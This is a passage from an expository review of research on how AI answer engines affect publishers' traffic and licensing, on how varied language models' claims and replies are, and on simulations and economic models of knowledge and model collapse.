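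The Washington Post tested AI answers in its site search in October and November 2024. It assigned 10,922 readers to see the usual results below an answer that cited up to five Post articles, and 26,639 to see only the results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. But all the articles belonged to the Post, so every click helped the organization that had paid for the reporting, which Google's Overviews do not guarantee.

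Earlier services that reused publishers' work often increased the publishers' traffic. When Google News closed in Spain, for example, Spanish news sites lost visits. But Google News showed only a headline and a short extract, so people still had to visit the publisher's site to read the story.

### Blocking, licences and payment per crawl

A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore this request. Liu cites research in which news sites lost traffic rank after blocking the crawler for OpenAI's search product, but not after blocking the one that collects training text. A site can therefore lose readers by refusing to appear in AI answers, though it loses little by withholding training text.

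Reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as misinformation sites do, according to other work that Liu cites. Blocking can therefore leave AI companies with worse material, while the sites that block become less visible, as Grossman and colleagues found in their audit of AI Overviews.

Publishers can also license their content to AI companies. OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024, and Google has one with Reddit. Google also pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, according to trade press reports from September 2026 that Liu cites. A licence replaces some of the lost income but does not bring back the readers who might have subscribed, commented or corrected a mistake.

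Wikipedia cannot charge for the use of its text, because its licence lets anyone reuse the articles for free. The Wikimedia Foundation instead charges large companies for fast, reliable access to well-organized data. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the foundation charges Google and Meta, among others, and slows down some scrapers.

Payment per crawl could help sites that are too small to negotiate. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, began testing a system in which a site's server quotes an AI crawler a price and sends the page if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Sites have reason to want payment, since Anthropic crawled nearly 50,000 pages for every visitor it sent back, according to a Cloudflare figure cited by Henner. But a company may pay once for a page and use it in many answers. Websites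 also cannot easily charge Google, because it uses the same crawler for Overviews and ordinary search.

### The right to leave AI Overviews

Before the British order of June 2026, a site could not stay out of Overviews without losing something in ordinary search, an arrangement economists call a tie. It had to either leave search altogether or hide its text extracts from Google, which left its search listings without a description. The British regulator cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a similar change cut traffic to news publishers by 45%.

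The education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google over this arrangement in 2025. A US district court dismissed both suits in 2026, and both companies have appealed. The court dismissed Penske's suit because the company had made no formal agreement with Google. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google used publishers' work without letting them refuse.

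The British regulator moved faster, and Google complied with its order by creating a setting that removes a site from both Overviews and AI Mode. Some British sites could use the setting from 17 June, and Google opened it to all websites worldwide on 31 August. Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages by March 2027. Like the 1945 judgment against the AP, the order changes the terms of access and still lets the company write its own reports.

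Almost no sites left Google's AI Overviews. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in ordinary search but had disappeared from Overviews. One set of records included 14,871 sites that blocked AI crawlers, the group most likely to want to leave. After the first week, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of them.

Liu then followed the same sites on the same searches until mid-November. Relative to sites that blocked nothing, the typical site that had blocked Google's AI training crawler appeared in Overviews 1.1 percentage points more often after the change, from a starting rate of 43%. If many sites had left, this figure would have been lower. Google cited Reddit and Amazon less often in September, but citations of similar sites that do not block its crawler also fell, and Reddit had recovered by November. These declines more likely came from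 a change in how Google chooses sources.

These results cover only eleven weeks. They also do not mean that publishers are happy with Overviews, because a site can lose visits by leaving alone even when all sites would gain by leaving together. Suppose a question used to bring each of ten sites 100 visits. With an Overview, each site gets 60, including five from its link in the answer. If one site leaves, Google writes the answer from the other nine, and the site that left gets 55. If all ten leave together, Google has nothing to summarize and each site gets 100 again.

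### Large and small publishers

The right to leave is worth most to publishers that Google would find hard to replace. A newspaper with exclusive reporting can threaten to withdraw it and ask for payment, even if it never carries out the threat. A recipe site can make the same threat, but Google can use another site's recipe. Liu therefore suggests that publishers might do better by bargaining as a group. The British rules do not provide for payment, as the competition lawyer Tim Cowen complains in *Study*, Stronach's article for MediaCat UK.

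Small publishers also seem to have lost a larger share of their search traffic than large ones. Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers* cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat: search traffic fell by about 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones. The figures do not separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as Google's adjustments to its rankings.

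Being large has not protected every publisher. On Point reports that Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes The New Yorker and Vogue, told its teams to plan as if they would get no visitors from search, though he expects search to supply a single-digit percentage of traffic. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, replied that people were also moving to podcasts and material from other users.

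Google's AI Overviews may not explain all of the publishers' losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But Google introduced Overviews to all American users more than two years into that period.

Licensing may make the publishers that do win payments more dependent on Google. Agarwal and Sen warn that they could come to rely on it for much of their income. A newspaper with a million readers can lose some and carry on, but one that lives on a single company's licence fees has no other customer to turn to if that company offers less when the contract ends.

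## How many different claims and ideas models produce

An AI Overview can link to nine obscure sites and still make the same points as every other answer on the subject, so researchers have started to measure how varied the answers themselves are. Some count the separate claims that models make, and others score how similar whole replies are. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same models.

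### From replies to claims

The largest count of claims is in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026). It covers 27 models from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. The oldest came out in November 2022 and the newest, GPT-5, in August 2025. Wright and colleagues chose 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons. The other 125, such as the Falklands War for Argentina and the Soweto uprising for South Africa, came from 12 countries.

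Each of the 27 models answered the same 200 requests, such as to write an essay, about each of 155 topics. Each model did this twice, once from its training alone and once with passages retrieved from Google's top 20 results. This produced about 1.7 million replies.

A language model then split the replies into single claims, three sentences at a time, which produced 70 million claims. Another program grouped two claims together only if each implied the other, which is stricter than grouping sentences that look alike. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity, although they contradict each other.

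In an automated check, about 14% of the similar claims left out of a group belonged in it. Each of these mistakes adds a false extra group, for both models and web pages.

### Hill–Shannon diversity

A simple count of the groups would give a claim that appears in every reply the same weight as one that appears once. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the range of species in different places. If p is the share of all claims that belongs to each group, the diversity is:

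D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If a model makes four claims equally often, each p is 0.25 and D is 4. If one claim has a share of 85% and three others have 5% each, D is about 1.8, slightly less than for a model that makes two claims equally often. The formula for the effective number of websites squares the shares, so rare claims count for less and the result would be about 1.4.

Sample size can distort the comparison, since rare claims turn up only after many replies. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, which is the chance that the next claim would fall into a group they had already found. For n claims, where f₁ groups appear once and f₂ groups appear twice:

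coverage = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × (n − 1)f₁ ÷ [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

A sample of 100 claims with 20 groups that appear once and 10 that appear twice has a coverage of about 80%, so roughly one new claim in five would belong to a group not yet in the sample. For each topic, the models' samples were trimmed to match the coverage of the least complete one.

### More varied than before, less varied than the web

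Over these three years, newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older models of similar size, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 scored highest, with an average D of 2,621, more than five times the score of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

However, no model matched ordinary search. Wright and colleagues searched Google for each topic's name on 1 January 2026 and put the top 40 pages through the same procedure. The pages scored 3,110, or 18.7% more than GPT-5.

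Retrieval closed part of the gap. The average model scored about 940 from its training alone and about 1,600 with retrieved passages. Commercial answer engines may gain less, because Wright and colleagues deliberately varied the passages a model received from one request to the next.

Retrieval also helped more with some topics than others, and most with general topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain tended to be larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics). Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, which probably gave them thinner results about some other countries.

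They also compared the claims that models made from training with Wikipedia articles about topics from eight countries, in English and in the local language. For five of the eight countries, the models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local-language ones. The reverse was not significant for any country. All the requests were in English, so the results may not apply to requests in Portuguese or Korean. But a person who asks in English about an event in another country is more likely to get the English-language account, even when people who live there have written other things about it.

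Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Small models scored about 1,130, medium-sized ones about 910 and large ones about 720. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. Small models may also score higher because they make more factual mistakes, since D includes false claims as well as true ones. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so the pattern is based on the other three model families and provides little evidence about GPT-5.

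### Whether forty web pages are a fair comparison

AI answers should be compared with what people read before answer engines, and hardly anyone reads forty pages about one topic. In the Pew browsing data, people didn't click on an ordinary result in most visits to a results page. Those who do click tend to choose from the same few links at the top, so even all searchers together may read much less than the forty pages contain.

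The pages also varied widely in length. Half of them had no more than about 2,100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the average was 12,836, so the longer half must have supplied more than nine-tenths of the text. Few readers finish documents that long. Timing may have helped the web too, since a page from late 2025 about Donald Trump or Xi Jinping can include events that happened after a model's training ended.

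However, Wright and colleagues meant each total to represent what many people would see between them, not what one person would see by asking a chatbot about democracy in 200 different ways. Their search baseline may therefore be too low, because they searched only for the topic's name, while real searchers add their own words and get different pages. The forty pages also had much lower coverage than the models' replies, so they left more of the web's claims uncounted.

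The 18.7% gap is therefore a reasonable minimum for how much more the web offers on these topics, but a poor estimate of how much more a searcher learns. To measure that, researchers would have to record what searchers and chatbot users read and check how much of it was true.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The finding that diversity rose contrasts with a better-known result. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that models repeat themselves and each other when a request has many good answers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

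Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and focused on 25 of those models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed some randomness in its word choice.

To compare two replies, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If we treat the two lists as arrows, a and b, their cosine similarity is:

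similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The similarity score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. For 79% of the requests, replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

Some replies also shared exact wording. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, though this is less surprising because Alibaba makes both.

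In the paper's main example, Jiang and colleagues asked the 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted 50 replies from each. They reported that the replies formed "just two primary clusters", one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. They worried that people who repeatedly saw such replies would start to think more alike. They did not establish why the models converged, but listed shared training data and post-training among the possible causes.

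### The metaphors about time

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked this example in September 2026. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Another model, Claude Fable 5, then read nearly all of the 750 replies and recorded what each one compared time to. A model that had not seen these labels separately labeled 100 of the replies, and its labels matched every time.

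A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4%, and a weaver in 13.6%. Fires, trains, glaciers and candles appeared in smaller numbers. These figures add up to more than 100% because some replies contained several metaphors. The effective number of metaphors, calculated with the Hill–Shannon diversity formula, was 6.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as one dominant metaphor with a long tail rather than two clusters. But most of the tail came from 132 replies, all from five of the 15 models, that offered the user a choice of metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number fell to 1.86.

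They also obtained 2,150 of the original study's replies, from 43 of its models. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues were therefore wrong about the weaving cluster, but the river cluster was at least as dominant as they had implied.

Time was also a topic unusually likely to produce similar replies. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, travel and food, time produced the least variety among replies from the same model.

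### How alike two different ideas look

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how replies that differ would score. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of replies to different requests, which had very low scores. But such pairs share no subject, so almost any two sensible answers to the same question would look similar by comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a harder comparison, so they looked for pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 sorted the replies by their main idea. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped the replies by their embeddings, and the researchers took pairs from different groups.

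| Pairs of replies | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas, as sorted by a model | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas, as grouped by an algorithm | 32% |
| Same request and same model, all pairs | 61.2% |

Jiang and colleagues obtained the last figure with a sampling method meant to increase variety. They found at least as much repetition with ordinary settings.

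A fifth to a third of pairs with different ideas therefore pass the threshold that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70–0.72, about the same as the lowest averages they found between different models. At that level, we cannot tell from the score whether two models had the same idea or just wrote about the same subject.

The evidence for repetition within a model is still fairly strong, even though the similarity scores exaggerated it. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. The models also repeated the river metaphor, and that result does not depend on embeddings.

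The evidence that models have become interchangeable is weaker. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar replies out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. Completely distinct models would give a count of one, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that models that were impossible to tell apart would give about 22. The average was about eight, which is closer to the count for distinct models.

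The choice of measure may also explain why Jiang and colleagues' account seems to conflict with the rise in diversity. When Wright and colleagues applied a version of the similarity score to the replies in their own study, most of the improvement over time disappeared, along with the differences due to retrieval and model size. GPT-5 still scored as more varied than GPT-4o. A long essay can contain many new facts and still resemble other essays on its topic, so models' claims may have become more varied while their replies remained similar to one another.

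### Comparisons with people

Neither side in this dispute measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and a thousand people might choose that comparison about as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human replies to three requests but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

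Davey, Adelöw and colleagues found a way around this in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026). They took 390 requests in 13 languages from a collection of volunteer-written conversations in which about three people had answered each request. They had 23 open-weight models answer the same requests 50 times each.

Replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, replies from different models 0.750, and replies from different people 0.657. The human figure supports part of Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism, since even people who answer independently score well above zero when they write about the same thing. But the models were still more alike than the people, with 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models scoring above the human average. The eight exceptions all involved very small models whose writing broke down outside English.

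The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. Comparing one model with several people more than doubles the gap, to 0.200. Davey and colleagues argue that the second comparison is justified because most people hear from many others but consult the same model. This reasonably describes what people are exposed to, although people also tell one another what they have read.

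Models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, which could have made their replies look more alike. Davey and colleagues cut every reply to its first 500 characters, and the gap for single models hardly changed. The gap also appeared when they measured similarity without embeddings, by counting the short strings of letters that two replies shared. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models.

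Different models gave more similar answers than different people did in 12 of the 13 languages, but in Basque the people's answers were more similar. When single models were compared with people, the gap in similarity also tended to be larger in languages the model could translate into well, so some of the variety in weaker languages may come from poor writing. Three human answers per request are too few to show the full range of what people would write, and the volunteers may not resemble ordinary users. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that people's own preference for familiar answers doesn't fully explain the convergence.

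*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett also found models' answers to standard creativity tests to be more alike than people's. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), people and models rated emotions on a six-point scale, and the people spread their answers more evenly across it than the models did.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), models imitated a group of human writers. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including those whose members had used AI to come up with ideas. Having the models write in each participant's own language made the simulated groups more varied, as did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but neither change made them as varied as the human groups.

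### Changing the request

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make models more varied by using min-p sampling, a way of choosing each next word that is meant to allow more unusual choices without producing nonsense. Most pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8. The researchers concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, partly because users should not have to find the right settings themselves.

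Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, is weak evidence about others, and that Jiang and colleagues did not test any change in training. They also point to human ratings collected by min-p's inventors. Some of the same researchers reanalysed those ratings and found no sign that min-p increased diversity in the first place.

They then tested five rewordings of the request on 12 topics and 15 models, and all five made the replies' embeddings more varied. One rewording asked the model to answer as a poet who avoids clichés. Another asked it to think of the metaphor most language models would give and choose a different one.

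The effect on ideas was smaller. In the plain version, the most common idea made up 48% of the replies that Claude Fable 5 could classify. The strongest rewordings reduced this to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of replies that Claude could not classify also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

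Rewording therefore makes a model give its most common answer less often, but nobody has shown that it produces more ideas. A company could easily add such instructions to a request without the user doing anything. An instruction to avoid clichés may suit poetry better than a question about history, where the common answer is often right.

### A few standard answers where many are valid

For factual questions, variety is useful only if the different answers are correct. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) therefore measured what share of the valid answers a model gives. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on two kinds of task: writing about a well-known person in one of six professions, and proving one of nine mathematical results.

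The models repeatedly named the same people. Each of the ten models replied 100 times to six prompts about physicists, such as requests for a poem or a short biography. Together they named only 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list, and Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles on a well-known physicist. For composers, the models named 121 out of 4,983, and none named the film composers Hans Zimmer or John Williams. Coverage was highest for women philosophers, at 77 out of 316.

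Raising the temperature made little difference. In one example, Gemini 3 changed the title and style of a story about a chemist but still wrote about Antoine Lavoisier.

Results in mathematics were similar. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but when Kirsten and colleagues asked the models ten times for a proof, they kept giving Euclid's. That proof suits most people who ask, but a student who wants to learn other techniques would not find out from these answers that any exist.

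Such requests are common. Kirsten and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 500 questions that people had asked a chatbot, and it labeled 75% as having more than one valid answer. The people who asked those questions did not necessarily want a less familiar answer.

The low percentages for the Wikipedia lists look worse than they are. No reader expects a model to list 4,983 composers, and many people asked for a famous physicist would also name Einstein or Hawking. Kirsten and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we cannot tell how much narrower the models' answers are than people's. The repetition still matters because thirty pupils who all ask the same model may all write their essays about the same physicist.

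The models could produce many more names than they normally gave. Ten separate replies to the same prompt named 2.9 different people on average. When a user kept asking for a different person in one conversation, ten replies named 8.2.

Pushing models harder for variety also led to mistakes. Kirsten and colleagues ran a version in which each new request listed the people the model had already named and told it to avoid them. Of the people the small model Qwen 2.5 then named, 71% were not well-known members of the profession, and some did not exist. A measure that did not check the names would have counted these as extra diversity, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding that small models make a wider range of claims.

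Different models also tended to give different answers. To prove Fermat's little theorem, OpenAI's models usually relied on a more general theorem by Leonhard Euler, while Google's built the proof up from one number to the next. Across the prompts about people, with ten replies to each, the average model named 54 different people, but the ten models together named 227. If they had all drawn on the same short list, the total would have been much closer to 54. Davey and colleagues likewise found more variety when they switched models than when they asked the same one again.

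## Whether reliance on AI narrows knowledge over time

Newer language models make a wider range of claims than older ones, but the narrowing that Innis attributed to monastic copying took centuries, as each generation chose from what the last had kept. In a similar process with AI, people would learn something from a language model and write about it, and later models would train on what they wrote. Researchers have built several simulations and mathematical models of this loop.

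### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. The second part of the definition covers a book that is still in an archive but that nobody considers worth reading.

Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The curve is a metaphor, and he does not claim that truth has this shape. In each round, 25 people choose one of three options: pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, which is like doing research in an archive; pay less for an AI sample, which comes only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average; or learn nothing. The AI's range covers about 55% of a normal curve, so it leaves out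 nearly half.

The public's picture of the world is a second curve, which a computer draws from the 100 most recent samples of both kinds. Peterson measures how far it is from the true curve with the Hellinger distance:

H = √[½ × Σ(√p − √q)²]

Here p and q are each idea's shares under the two curves. The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

People gain more if their sample brings the public's picture closer to the truth. A sample that reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 is worth 0.1, multiplied by a number that is higher for people who get more out of learning. Nobody knows in advance what a sample will be worth, so people estimate it from past rounds. In the main version, they move their estimate 5% of the way toward the latest result each round.

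Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over and treats the public's current picture of knowledge as complete. It searches only within the range of that picture, and the AI's limits shrink to the same range.

The table gives Peterson's results after nine generations. The last column shows what each distance would mean in a simpler case, a question with two equally well-supported answers.

| Price of an AI sample | Distance from the truth | Equivalent split between two equally good answers |
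|---|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 | 63 to 37 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 79 to 21 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | about 95 to 5 |

The 20% discount more than doubles the distance. Peterson writes that the 50% discount makes it 3.2 times as large, but the distances he reports give a ratio of about 4.4.

Cheap information does harm in this model because every sample counts equally toward public knowledge. A person who buys the AI sample saves money but shifts that knowledge toward the middle for everyone else.

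### When people's own search prevents collapse

People in Peterson's model can correct the problem themselves. If most of them buy AI samples, the public neglects the tails, and a rare idea becomes more valuable to anyone who finds one. A person will pay for a full sample when:

personal multiplier × (expected gain from a full sample − expected gain from an AI sample) > difference in price

Collapse is mild if AI is only slightly cheaper or if people notice quickly that rare knowledge has become more valuable. Fast learning can make up for a large discount. People who hardly update their estimates of that value keep buying the cheaper AI sample long after it has stopped being the better choice.

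The results also depend on how much the AI leaves out. If it covers everything within two standard deviations, relying on it has little effect. In practice, how much it covers depends partly on how people ask. Peterson asked several language models which philosophers had written about well-being, and scored from 0 to 1 how evenly they spread their answers. The average was 0.55 for a plain question but 0.86 when the request named a region, such as China or the Islamic world.

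The assumption about generations matters even more. Knowledge keeps narrowing only because each generation is assumed to mistake what it inherited for everything there is. Without that assumption, the public loses some of the ideas outside the AI's range and then the loss stops. The assumption fits medieval readers better than web users, who can still reach most older pages. Successive language models have not followed Peterson's pattern so far either, since the range of claims they make has grown.

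On the other hand, Peterson's discounts of 20% and 50% look small. Asking a chatbot takes far less time than spending a day in an archive, so the temptation to use one is stronger than those discounts imply.

### Training on AI text

A second kind of loss, called model collapse, happens when developers train language models on text that earlier models generated. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, demonstrated it with a simple model that picks each word based on the words just before it. The first version trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It then generated a text of the same length to train the next version, and so on for twelve generations.

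With no new human text, only 20% of the rare words remained at the end. The share was 49% when 10% of each training text came fresh from Darwin, and 86% when half did. When Le kept all the earlier texts and added to them, no rare words disappeared.

Most of this loss is due to chance. A word that appears once in 30,000 words has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next 30,000, and once it is gone, the model can't bring it back. Le predicted the share of surviving words to within 0.03 at every stage by calculating the effect of chance alone.

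Filtering the text removed even more of the rare words. Developers commonly filter training text for quality. When Le kept the sentences that looked most probable compared with a separate sample of Darwin's writing, only 2% of the rare words remained. This kind of filter removes unusual words first because they look improbable.

Developers can avoid this form of collapse by keeping their old human text, but old text goes out of date. Le combines both problems in one equation for the share of facts that a series of language models still gets right:

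next share = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × current share

In each generation of text, a share φ is fresh human writing and the rest is copied from the previous generation. Copying preserves a proportion σ of the accurate content, and a proportion u of facts stops being true each generation. With φ at 30% and σ at 90%, the accurate share of the text settles at 81% if facts never change, or 75% if 5% of them change each generation. With no fresh writing, the accurate share falls to zero.

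Answer engines retrieve web pages, so they can also recycle their own answers without any new training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this and finds that a language model's responses narrow when the documents it retrieves contain its own earlier answers. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article about them could have the same effect, and software that detects AI writing would not flag the article because a person wrote it. Writers who all used Google's top results caused the same problem before AI, but each article took more work to produce.

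### Several language models instead of one

Le's experiment follows a single line of language models, whereas real models also train on text that their competitors wrote. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several models helps. They divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small language model, so that each of four copies, for example, received 200,000 tokens. After training, every copy wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled this text, divided it equally among the copies, and trained them again, for ten rounds in total. They scored each group by how well its members predicted real Wikipedia text.

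The single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. The best group size rose as the experiment went on, and with a larger language model it reached 16 by the tenth round. Replacing 10% of the AI text with real Wikipedia text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed which group size was best.

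Adding more models did not always help. The group still collapsed when Hodel and West added similar models instead of giving each model a different part of the data. Pairing models from different families, OPT and GPT-2, worked better than pairing two from the same family. The largest AI companies train on much of the same web text, so a market with five of them may be less varied than it appears.

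Dividing the data also gives each model less to train on, which complicates the experiment. Hodel and West think this accounts for part of the benefit, because training on a lot of poor text does more damage than training on a little, but their checks suggest it cannot explain the whole difference. They also measured how well the models predicted text, and a model could do well on that without offering a wider range of views.

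*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which people form opinions by averaging those of their contacts. An AI system also averages everyone's opinions and reports the result back to them. If the system updates too quickly, it keeps picking up opinions it has just influenced, and no range of weights it could give different groups reliably makes people better informed. Separate systems for separate topics or communities do reliably help, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic. However, people in the model receive no new evidence after the start, so it leaves out the main way people correct a shared mistake.

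### The incentive to learn

New evidence comes from people who investigate things themselves, and AI may give them less reason to do so. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) offers the most fully developed economic model of this problem. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about one patient and adds a little to what all doctors know, but benefits directly only from learning about the patient. If AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor studies less, and the profession learns less.

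They measure shared knowledge by its precision, which is higher when people are less uncertain about the world. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

next stock = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (current stock + new learning) + rate of change in the world]

If the stock of shared knowledge is 4, new learning is 1 and the rate of change is 0.05, the stock stays at 4. If new learning drops to 0.5 and stays there, the stock gradually falls to about 2.9. In the full model, learning falls further, because shared knowledge makes it easier to understand a particular case. When shared knowledge shrinks, people gain less from studying the case, so they study even less.

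Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how much people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces shared knowledge but does not trap it at zero. If it is above 4, so that a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than 4%, shared knowledge can fall to zero if it starts too low. Once AI advice is accurate enough, it falls to zero from any starting point.

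In this model, very accurate AI eventually leaves people worse off, even without a trap. Better ways of pooling what people learn leave them better off and make collapse less likely.

An elasticity above 4 would mean that effort responds steeply. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that requirements such as medical training make effort less elastic. They also assume that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge, but a patient with no medical training can still benefit from taking the right pill.

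In the main version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems prove new theorems that computers can check. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, the stock of general knowledge can still fall to a low level, but never to zero.

Le uses an older result, Rogers' paradox, to show how people could gain nothing from AI even if knowledge does not collapse. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 and the effort of finding it yourself subtracts 20, which leaves you with 80. Copying takes no effort but sometimes gives you an outdated answer. People will switch to copying as long as copies are right more than 80% of the time. As more people copy, fewer check what is currently true, and the copies get worse until both methods are worth 80 on average. Everyone is then as well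 off as if nobody had copied. People can avoid this outcome by copying first, checking the answer, and investigating for themselves if it fails.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People may also be slow to check AI answers if they mistake them for independent confirmation of what they already think. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench false beliefs. A user tells a chatbot what they believe, the developer trains the next version on such conversations, and that version repeats the belief to the user. The user counts the answer as new evidence and becomes more confident, although the answer is partly based on what they said earlier.

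In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. They take their own measurements, which are imprecise but right on average, and consult an AI system that learns from all of them. Everyone eventually becomes confident of a false answer if:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 0.1 means giving the other party's evidence one-tenth of its stated weight. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or exactly 1. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, but above 1 they double-count old opinions faster than new measurements can correct them.

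An AI system with millions of users may not narrow knowledge, although the formula seems to imply that it would. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions. If developers do the same, the product in the formula need not rise with the number of users. The product also falls if users realize that the AI may be repeating their own views.

In a simulation in ordinary language, GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum on four topics, including whether falling populations would be good for future generations. In each round, another copy of GPT-4.1 Nano summarized all the opinions, and the simulated people revised their views. On every topic, the group converged on a position near one extreme. But the same model played everyone, and none of the simulated people received outside evidence, so agreement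 was much easier than it would be among real people.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in among real users. They analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on WildChat, a site that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion.

The variety of these concepts fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. There was enough data to check three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend on the main measure turned downward on all three. Among the most active 1% of users, switches were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

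People's messages show what they ask about, which may differ from what they believe. A better version of the chatbot could also lead people to use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they are unsure why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

### Whether people's writing and beliefs have converged

Some experiments have found that people write more alike when they use AI. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite one by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which essays written with ChatGPT were much more similar to one another. Qiu and colleagues cite other studies in which groups that used AI produced a narrower range of ideas or opinions. These studies are better evidence of convergence than the WildChat data, because the researchers compared people who used AI with people who did not.

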